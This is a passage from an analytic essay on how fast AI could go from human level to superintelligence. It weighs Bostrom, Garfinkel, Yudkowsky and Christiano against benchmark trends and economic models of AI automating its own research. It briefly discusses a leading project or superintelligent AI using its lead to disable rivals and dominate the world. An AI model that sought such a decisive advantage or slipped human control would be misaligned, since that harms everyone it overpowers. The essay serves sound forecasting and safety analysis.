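Even a moderate takeoff can produce one winner if it speeds up near the end. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and it starts six months ahead of its rival. It finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and can use that time to disable its competitors. If the lead were one month, as in the race to put a person in space, the rival would already be two months past the crossover when the leader finished, and the outcome would be much less certain.

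The assumed shape of recalcitrance also has a large effect here. If intelligence doubles every 18 months, a six-month lead keeps the front-runner 26% ahead for as long as the trend lasts. If both projects instead follow Bostrom's explosive curve, the same lead makes the front-runner about 260 times as capable as its rival by the time the front-runner's capability has grown a thousandfold from the crossover. As in the earlier example of a seven-day lead, both curves pass through every intermediate level of ability.

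The calculation also leaves out any movement of ideas or people between the projects. Bostrom recognises that imitation usually helps those behind, but argues that a follower who falls too far back may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. An AI project might also keep secrets better than a company, because rivals cannot hire away software as they can disgruntled employees. But he notes that someone could steal an AI by copying it onto a portable drive.

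A large lead does not guarantee domination either. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its monopoly to control the world. Bostrom attributes such restraint to the enormous losses a war would bring, aversion to risk, and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together. A superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. That reply depends on the AI's goals and whether people can control it, so it goes beyond the argument about takeoff speed.

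### Garfinkel's objection that the world will not stand still

Ben Garfinkel objects to the picture of one very capable system arriving in a world that otherwise looks like today's. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, he describes a more gradual alternative in which AI systems become able to do a few more human tasks each year. Individual systems also become more general, work on longer tasks and need less supervision. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other advanced systems may already be in use.

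Bostrom fixes both the human and the civilization baseline at their 2014 levels, so a machine completes his takeoff when it far exceeds the capability of humanity in 2014. Fixed baselines keep the measure consistent, but a machine's ability to dominate depends on its advantage over the world that exists at the time. If other AI systems have made governments and companies a hundred times as capable by then, a machine that only equals the humanity of 2014 would be in no position to dominate them.

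Garfinkel also expects a gradual approach to bring smaller failures before anyone builds systems whose failures could destroy the world. He concedes that foresight does not guarantee a solution, as climate change shows, but thinks it is much better than waking up one day to a different climate.

Bostrom considers this kind of world when he discusses a moderate takeoff. He imagines digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, with mass protests and demands for a guaranteed income. He could also answer that a world full of capable AI is still vulnerable if one project pulls ahead after the crossover, because rivals only months behind may have far weaker systems. That would be true if growth at that stage is extremely steep and the leader keeps its best systems to itself. If it sells access to them, as AI companies now do, its customers and competitors get some of the benefit.

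Garfinkel's objection therefore weakens the case for sudden emergence more than the case for explosive change afterward. That change could still come, but the world would have had some warning first.

### What Bostrom has written since 2024

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that, judging by the interests of people already alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his advice, for many of the cases he models, to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

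This is advice to developers, not a new forecast of takeoff speed, so it is not evidence that he has abandoned his 2014 position. But developers can follow it only if they can recognise AGI when they have it and can still stop. They might manage that in a takeoff lasting months, but Bostrom argued in 2014 that the outcome of one lasting hours would depend essentially on preparations people had already made.

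## Checking the arguments against the record of machine learning

Yudkowsky and Bostrom set out their main arguments years before the first large language models, so later events can test them, but only partly, because most of what they wrote concerns a takeoff that has not happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2021 debate, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden catastrophe, so the two forecasts are the same until the catastrophe comes. The record can still count against claims about the years before a takeoff, such as the claim that no useful systems would come first.

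A fair test must also separate predictions from possibilities. Bostrom often described ways a fast takeoff could happen without calling them likely, so he was not wrong if events went differently. The table gives each writer's own position, and those of Hanson and Christiano, who argued the other side.

| Question | What each writer expected | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few insights or scale? | Yudkowsky: a few insights and fairly simple algorithms. Hanson: a large stock of content. Bostrom: a single missing insight was possible. | A simple training method, applied to enormous amounts of text and computation | Hits for Yudkowsky on simplicity and Hanson on content. Scale has mattered more than Yudkowsky suggested. |
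| One small project or several heavily funded laboratories? | Yudkowsky: one project pulls ahead, though not necessarily a small one. Bostrom: either was possible. Christiano: a giant industry. | Several rich laboratories that overtake one another often | Hit for Christiano. Yudkowsky's claim about the takeoff itself is untested. |
| No useful predecessors or a long series? | Yudkowsky: the decisive system might appear before its predecessors became major products. Christiano: slightly worse versions come first and matter. | A long series of products that people pay for | Hit for Christiano so far |
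| Narrow tools or general ability? | Yudkowsky: one method could master many fields. Hanson: many separate methods and much knowledge. | One kind of training produces ability in many fields, at uneven levels | Hit for Yudkowsky, with a qualification about depth |
| Little or much economic effect beforehand? | Yudkowsky: world growth of about 5% a year until shortly before the end. Christiano: probably a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling. | AI revenue multiplies each year, but world output shows no comparable change | Undecided |

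### Insights, content and scale

Language models have borne out Yudkowsky's view on simple algorithms and Hanson's on content, but the role of scale fits Yudkowsky's picture less well. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the first transformative AI would come from discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to GPT-3. He could still be right, since transformative AI has not arrived. But so far, larger training runs have produced far more useful ability than his emphasis on a "secret sauce" would suggest.

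An exchange in the comments on the same debate shows why new insights need not cause jumps. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that trends continue only if somebody finds the next method in time, because each method improves quickly and then levels off. In his view, GPT-3 mattered because it showed that a trend many people had written off was still going.

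A field can depend on important insights and still advance smoothly, if each new method takes over at about the level where progress on the last one is slowing. Yudkowsky's success in predicting simple algorithms is therefore little evidence for a jump. A jump would also require an insight whose first working version is far better than everything before it.

### How long one laboratory stays ahead

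In 2021 Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of sudden progress. Christiano replied that too few people had been interested in the problem to make the intermediate advances. He expected far fewer such surprises in a world that invested hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that such a world would arrive, because he thought regulation would make profitable uses of AI hard to deploy. Investment has since reached that scale, and the largest technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and their equipment.

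The leading AI models have held their leads for less time, as Christiano's argument implies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model stays on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2026, models whose parameters anyone can download were on average only four months behind the best closed models.

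More frequent releases account for part of this, since frequent small upgrades make the lead change hands more often. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory may have something better in private. A seven-week lead is harmless at the present pace but could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. The record therefore makes it seem less likely that an obscure project would overtake everybody, but it provides little evidence about whether one of the known leaders could pull away during a takeoff.

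### Predecessors, and breadth before depth

Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans suggests that breadth and depth of ability arrive together, once some missing component is added. Language models acquired breadth first. Yudkowsky noted this in 2021, when he described GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero as having "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but each had a wider range of abilities than an animal at a similar stage of mental development.

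But he doubted that anyone could infer from this that systems with most of the depth and breadth of human intelligence would come before the complete version. Something close to that has since happened in programming and mathematics, where each generation of models could do longer or harder work than the last and customers paid for it. This is the gradualists' clearest success, and it counts against the strongest form of sudden emergence, in which AI has little practical use until it reaches human-level intelligence.

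### Economic effects so far

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies multiplied by 3.2 in 2024 and by 4.7 in 2025, and that in early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. The estimate leaves out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate. Regulation has evidently not kept language models off the market. But Yudkowsky's examples of uses that regulation would block were houses and medicines, and AI has not transformed the supply of either.

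These growth rates are awkward for Christiano too. In his simple model, where AI output grows beside a fixed human output, the economy fails his output-doubling test if AI output more than triples every year. If AI output grew 4.7 times a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about 37% as much as humans, and total output would have risen by only about 37% over the previous four years. Revenue is a poor stand-in for output, and companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. But if growth stayed near the present rate until AI was a large part of the economy, Yudkowsky would be right that there would be little warning in world output, even without any jump in what AI can do.

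### The largest step on a public index

The ECI makes it possible to measure jumps in years of past progress, as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In the table for Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the largest step between record-setting models since GPT-4 was 6.6 points in 2024, from the 130.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet set on 20 June to the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini reached on 12 September. o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

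Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rate of progress before April 2024 at about 8.3 points a year. At that rate, the 6.6-point step was worth 0.80 years of progress. AI Impacts subtracts the time since the previous record, which was 84 days or 0.23 years, leaving a discontinuity of about seven months. The table repeats the calculation for the full o1, which gained another six points in December, and for the slower rate of 6 points a year that Epoch later estimated for non-reasoning models.

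| Step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Points gained | Time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Discontinuity at 8.3 points a year | Discontinuity at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 0.23 years | 0.57 years | 0.88 years |
| To o1, December 2024 | 12.7 | 0.49 years | 1.03 years | 1.62 years |

Even the figure least favourable to gradualists is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. At the earlier rate, a ten-year jump would have been a single step of more than 83 points, over twice the 36 points separating GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026.

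Epoch's older data contain one larger jump. In March 2022, GPT-3.5 scored 8.7 points above the previous record, equal to about eleven months of progress at the same rate. But few benchmarks cover models from that period, and the uncertainty range for GPT-3.5's score alone is 104 to 122, so the jump may be mostly noise.

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits technologies that change slowly. AI advances so much in a year that a jump worth two or three years of progress could upset a safety plan without meeting that threshold. The public record since GPT-4 contains no jump of that size either.

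A change of pace is much easier to find. Epoch AI now estimates that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared eight types of curve by fitting each to early data and checking it against later results. On three of its four measures, the best description was separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a "one-off jump" between them and faster growth afterwards. On the ECI, the line for reasoning models starts nearly five points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

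The size of this jump partly depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Epoch's earlier analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a jump, and it placed the change in slope in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. In the later study, several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well. The data support faster growth much more strongly than a sudden jump. Grace noticed the same combination of a step and faster growth, on a much larger scale, in many of the historical jumps that AI Impacts studied.

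The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, show a similar pattern. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Globaia's summary, it rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, which is about 15 doublings. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of spending on computation.

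### What the index can smooth away

An index fitted from many benchmarks detects broad jumps in ability well but narrow ones poorly. The statistical model behind the ECI assumes that one underlying ability accounts for most of a system's results. If a system suddenly became excellent at one dangerous task and stayed the same at everything else, the index would hardly move. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

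Once a model scores close to 100%, a benchmark also can't show how much better the next one is, and the index then depends on whatever harder tests exist. A system far beyond all of them would get a high score, but how far its ability exceeded that score would be very uncertain, so the index would understate the jump that Yudkowsky fears. Conversely, developers may train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes ability look greater than it is.

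Steady growth on the index also need not mean steady growth in AI's effects on the world. When Epoch introduced the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, steady growth in ECI means exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and the step to o1-mini multiplied the horizon by about 2.5.

Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, and developers have concentrated on them. Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch could have missed a change, because it has only about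 a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Still, the faster trend may not extend to work that is hard to check.

### Why single benchmarks look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the scores of the smaller models. If abilities can appear this way, one of them might be the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind.

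Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had caused much of the effect. An arithmetic answer earned nothing unless every digit was right, which made steady progress look like a jump, as in the earlier 50-step example. When they gave partial credit on the same tasks, performance rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

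Later research supports part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their average prediction error instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that a little extra training on a task makes the improvement appear in weaker models. The researchers could use this to predict some thresholds for models trained with up to four times as much computation. So some thresholds are real, and researchers can sometimes predict them, though not far ahead.

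The 2021 debaters had already argued about what follows from this. Branwen observed that a text-prediction score doesn't show in advance at what level a model will go from laughable to useful. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists point to smooth trends in underlying measures while surface abilities "do weird jumpy things", and then expect those abilities to change smoothly at AGI as well. Christiano answered that he would happily make gradual predictions about surface measures too, such as revenue, jobs or any benchmark in current use, and challenged Yudkowsky to propose a better one. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair as a warning about prediction, but it doesn't establish that a system past a threshold will be vastly more powerful than the one just before it.

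Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have climbed quickly in 2026. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, it reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The rate of improvement rose from about 7 percentage points a month to about 24, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

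Scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve, however, and rise fastest in the middle. A better measure is the odds of success, the score divided by its distance from 100%. For ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose 86-fold in the first four months and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they show extremely fast progress and no sign of a break between March and September. They also depend on the surrounding software. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

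Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because between them Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

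The way benchmarks are chosen makes such climbs look more abrupt. Designers publish a new benchmark when current models fail it, so scores start near zero, and developers then have a target to work on. A climb from 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months shows that AI passed through one range of difficulty quickly, but not whether its pace changed when it reached that range.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the best recent candidate for a jump by a single model. Anthropic said the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it to selected partners before any public release. Epoch's public table has no score for it. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161, but says this is probably slightly too high.

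Epoch's trend line stood at about 159.5 on the day of the announcement. A score of 161 would be 1.5 points above it, or less than six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. That score is well inside the range of roughly 157 to 164 where Epoch would have expected the next record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 about two weeks later.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own data, because whoever made it converted scores from the company's internal index. On that index, Mythos seemed to make about six months of progress in two, but even at face value, that puts it only four months ahead of trend. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, including Anthropic catching up after a period behind, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. If so, Anthropic may have made some of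 its future progress early and be unable to keep up that rate.

METR's test cannot settle the question. Todd projected from Anthropic's index that Mythos would have a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours. The published figure was about 17 hours, close to the existing trend, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too short.

The strongest evidence of a jump comes from outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. So although Mythos was roughly on trend in general ability, it seems to have coincided with an abrupt change in something people care about.

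The explanation may be a threshold, just as aeroplanes needed enough range before they could affect the Atlantic record. Once a model finds vulnerabilities reliably enough, organisations can run the search on a large scale. Existing software also contained a stock of undiscovered flaws, an overhang that the first good tool could exploit at once. The number disclosed in a month also depends on when organisations choose to publish. The spike is weak evidence of a leap in intelligence, but better evidence that a small step in general ability can have sudden effects in one field. General indices may not give warning of such effects.

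### From olympiad problems to research mathematics

The most striking rise over a longer period has been in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, one point short of gold. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

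The number of manuscripts is no evidence of a jump, since any count of AI-written papers starts at zero. AI progressed from school competitions to olympiad medals to FrontierMath to new results, passing through the levels one would expect, with months between them. Going from a silver medal to research took a little over two years. This is a good example of fast continuous progress, and it would have badly surprised anyone who expected the usual pace of mathematical software. The manuscripts could still contain a real discontinuity if mathematicians find that the best of them go far beyond anything earlier models could do. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders have no ordinary series of test results for comparing it with earlier models.

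The one clear forecast on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed was also about the olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that in 2021 he gave an 8% chance of an AI reaching gold by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither of the 2025 models managed.

Yudkowsky therefore did better on the gold medal, giving it about twice the probability that Christiano did. If a forecaster who put the probability of a jump at 5% treated the result as twice as likely if a jump is coming, that probability would rise to 9.5%. Even this increase is generous, because the forecasts were about mathematics. Yudkowsky may have been more willing to expect surprises in general, or Christiano may have underestimated how well reinforcement learning suits problems with checkable answers.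 Both thought a gold medal unlikely, and a gradualist who had foreseen reasoning models could have predicted one with confidence.

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which is also an update by a factor of about two. His 30% included steep but continuous rises as well as jumps. AI had come within a point of gold the year before, so the result supports a steep rise more than a jump.

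## Modelling the feedback loop when AI does AI research

Yudkowsky had no measured value for k, and Bostrom had none for recalcitrance. Researchers have since restated the argument using economists' models of innovation, whose quantities people can at least try to estimate. Most of this work concerns software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Developers can use better software without building factories, so a feedback loop through software alone could be the fastest.

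### The return to software research

Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. The return to software research, written r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient, while if r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Doubling efficiency therefore requires multiplying the total research done so far by 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies the total by that factor again, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. A fixed team of people would take longer to achieve each doubling than the last.

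Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can do twice as much research in a month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, but the research goes twice as fast, so the time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last if r is 0.7, the same time if r is 1.0, and about 0.89 times as long if r is 1.2. The table uses an invented figure of six months for the first doubling.

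| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With an r of 1.2, the first five take 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to 55 months, after which efficiency would be infinite, so something outside the rule has to stop the process before then. Until it stops, the efficiency curve steepens gradually and passes through every value on the way up. Someone who is sure that r is above 1 therefore has a reason to expect a fast continuous takeoff, but still needs a separate reason to expect AI to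 skip levels of ability.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only once AI does all the research. Before that, people still do some of the work, so doubling the efficiency of AI does not double the pace of research. If it raised the pace by 30% and r were 1.2, each doubling would take 1.37 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times under full automation. Progress could therefore slow while people are still needed and accelerate after full automation, even if r stayed the same.

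Training time is another limit. In the example with an r of 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, later doublings could not get shorter. But some improvements, such as faster code for running a finished model, need no retraining.

Efficiency gains are also limited. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, research can make it at most twice as fast. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies if AI can improve only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

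### Davidson's model of 2023

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson made an early attempt to put many of these effects into one simulation. He used it to forecast that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. He measured progress in "effective compute", physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

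He then asked how quickly developers would cross that gap. In a simple calculation with no help from AI, effective compute grew about threefold a year, so crossing the gap took eight years. A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raised this to about 12 years. When Davidson let AI take over a growing share of research and of the wider economy, the time fell to about five years. The feedback loop more than halved the time, even though developers crossed most of the gap before full automation. He also ran the simulation many times with different plausible inputs. The median was 2.9 years, a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

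Davidson expected superintelligence within a further year because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he thought AI that matched human professionals would increase the research effort going into software more than tenfold. Ten times that pace would mean ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, within a year.

The model assumes that AI ability improves continuously with research effort, so even its fastest runs are steep climbs without a jump, whatever numbers Davidson put in. A gradualist therefore cannot cite the simulation as evidence that jumps are unlikely. Davidson recognised this limitation and widened his personal forecast partly because of it. He gave a 10% chance that the crossing would take less than 0.3 years, whereas the simulation gave a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years. He also allowed for slower crossings than the simulation did, because the model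 ignored delays in training and deploying new systems.

### Forethought's estimates of r

Davidson's 2023 work was mostly about the approach to human-level AI. In his later research at Forethought, he studied what software alone could achieve once AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They guessed that such a process had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

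Three years of progress at the recent rate would be about 42 points on the ECI, more than the 36 that separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5. That much change in a year would strain most safety plans. But spread over monthly releases, it would come to about 3.5 points each, so no single release would need to score far above the one before.

The range for r covers opposite outcomes. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the process stalls almost at once. At 3.6, each takes 0.61 times as long, so ten doublings take about 15 months if the first takes six. The ceiling on software improvement is even less certain. In a discussion of the paper, one author conceded that the true uncertainty about this ceiling was much bigger than the calculation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on a very dramatic explosion.

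### Whether ideas are getting harder to find too quickly

Economists have good evidence that research becomes harder as a field advances. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reviews work by Nick Bloom and three colleagues, who found rising research costs across various industries. Their best-known example is the 18-fold rise in the research needed to keep Moore's law going. Thorstad also uses this example against Bostrom.

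The same figures give a value for r. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. People did most of the research, and better chips did not increase the number of people proportionally, so chip progress did not explode.

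Cunningham and colleagues make the same division for AI software. They take both software efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at the threshold of 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled each year in every case, r would range from about 0.4 to 2.1. Neither end is reliable, because the estimates measure different things over different periods and effort may have grown faster in recent years. Still, the published data on AI allow nearly as much disagreement as Davidson and Houlden's range, so the evidence doesn't support a firm claim that r is above 1 or that diminishing returns will soon stop the process.

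### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same, each has fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

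Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute is fixed, extra research labour can keep raising output when the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a limit when it is below 1. In a standard formula where labour and compute start out equally important, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

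Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an explosion requires labour to replace compute easily enough and self-improvement to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution implied that labour could replace compute fairly easily in their baseline model, but not in one that accounted for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of leading AI models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

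The strength of the feedback loop depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, a laboratory with abundant AI labour can design its tests more carefully, run them on small models and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each test needs. But if the important ideas show their value only in full-size models, the number of chips limits how many tests the laboratory can run.

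The history of algorithms gives some support to the second possibility. Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and others found faster algorithmic progress for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms help only if training compute also grows. A loop running through software alone would then soon stop until somebody installed more chips, however capable the AI researchers were. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were already building ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

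Compute can grow too. More capable AI earns more revenue, which can buy more chips and attract investment. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This second loop is slower because people have to build data centres and find the electricity for them. Local opposition can also hold it back, and led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

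### A first calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. By their test, it is strong enough if the product of three quantities is above 1.

The first is the return to research, r, which they set at 1. The second is how much AI ability improves as software becomes more efficient. They use the relationship between compute and the ECI to estimate a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. The third is how much each extra point raises the effective research effort, which must be about 15% for the product to reach 1.

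Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed for the 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said the company's AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

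At 9% a point, with staff and compute fixed, progress would slow, as each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last. If staff and compute kept growing at their former rates, however, the same loop would eventually raise the pace of software progress to about 2.3 times what it would have been without help from AI. A large speed-up alone therefore does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Some critics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron* make a related point about Anthropic, saying that its spending on compute has been growing even faster than the abilities of its models.

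In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He adds that about 15 minutes of human work was the longest research task at OpenAI that the company's models could complete without help 80% of the time, far less than benchmarks suggest. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

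Small changes to Cunningham and colleagues' inputs reverse their conclusion. If r were 2.1, the value implied by the highest estimate of software progress, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the loop would already have passed it. The gain per point may also have been rising, which the 9% average would not show. If AI made researchers only 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points, the rest of the fourfold gain would have come over the last eight, at about 15% a point, which is right at the threshold.

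Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR research note (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is best read as weak evidence that the loop had not passed the threshold by mid-2026, and it leaves open whether it will do so later.

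It also considers each company's loop without separating the part that depends on its rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when laboratories share improvements, the field as a whole can sustain an acceleration even if no single laboratory could. If there were two laboratories, and each unit of improvement at either one led to 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other, progress at each would die out alone, but together each unit would lead to 1.1 more. An acceleration of this kind would favour a global takeoff over one in which a single project leaves everyone else behind.

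### Whether faster research would make AI better at everything

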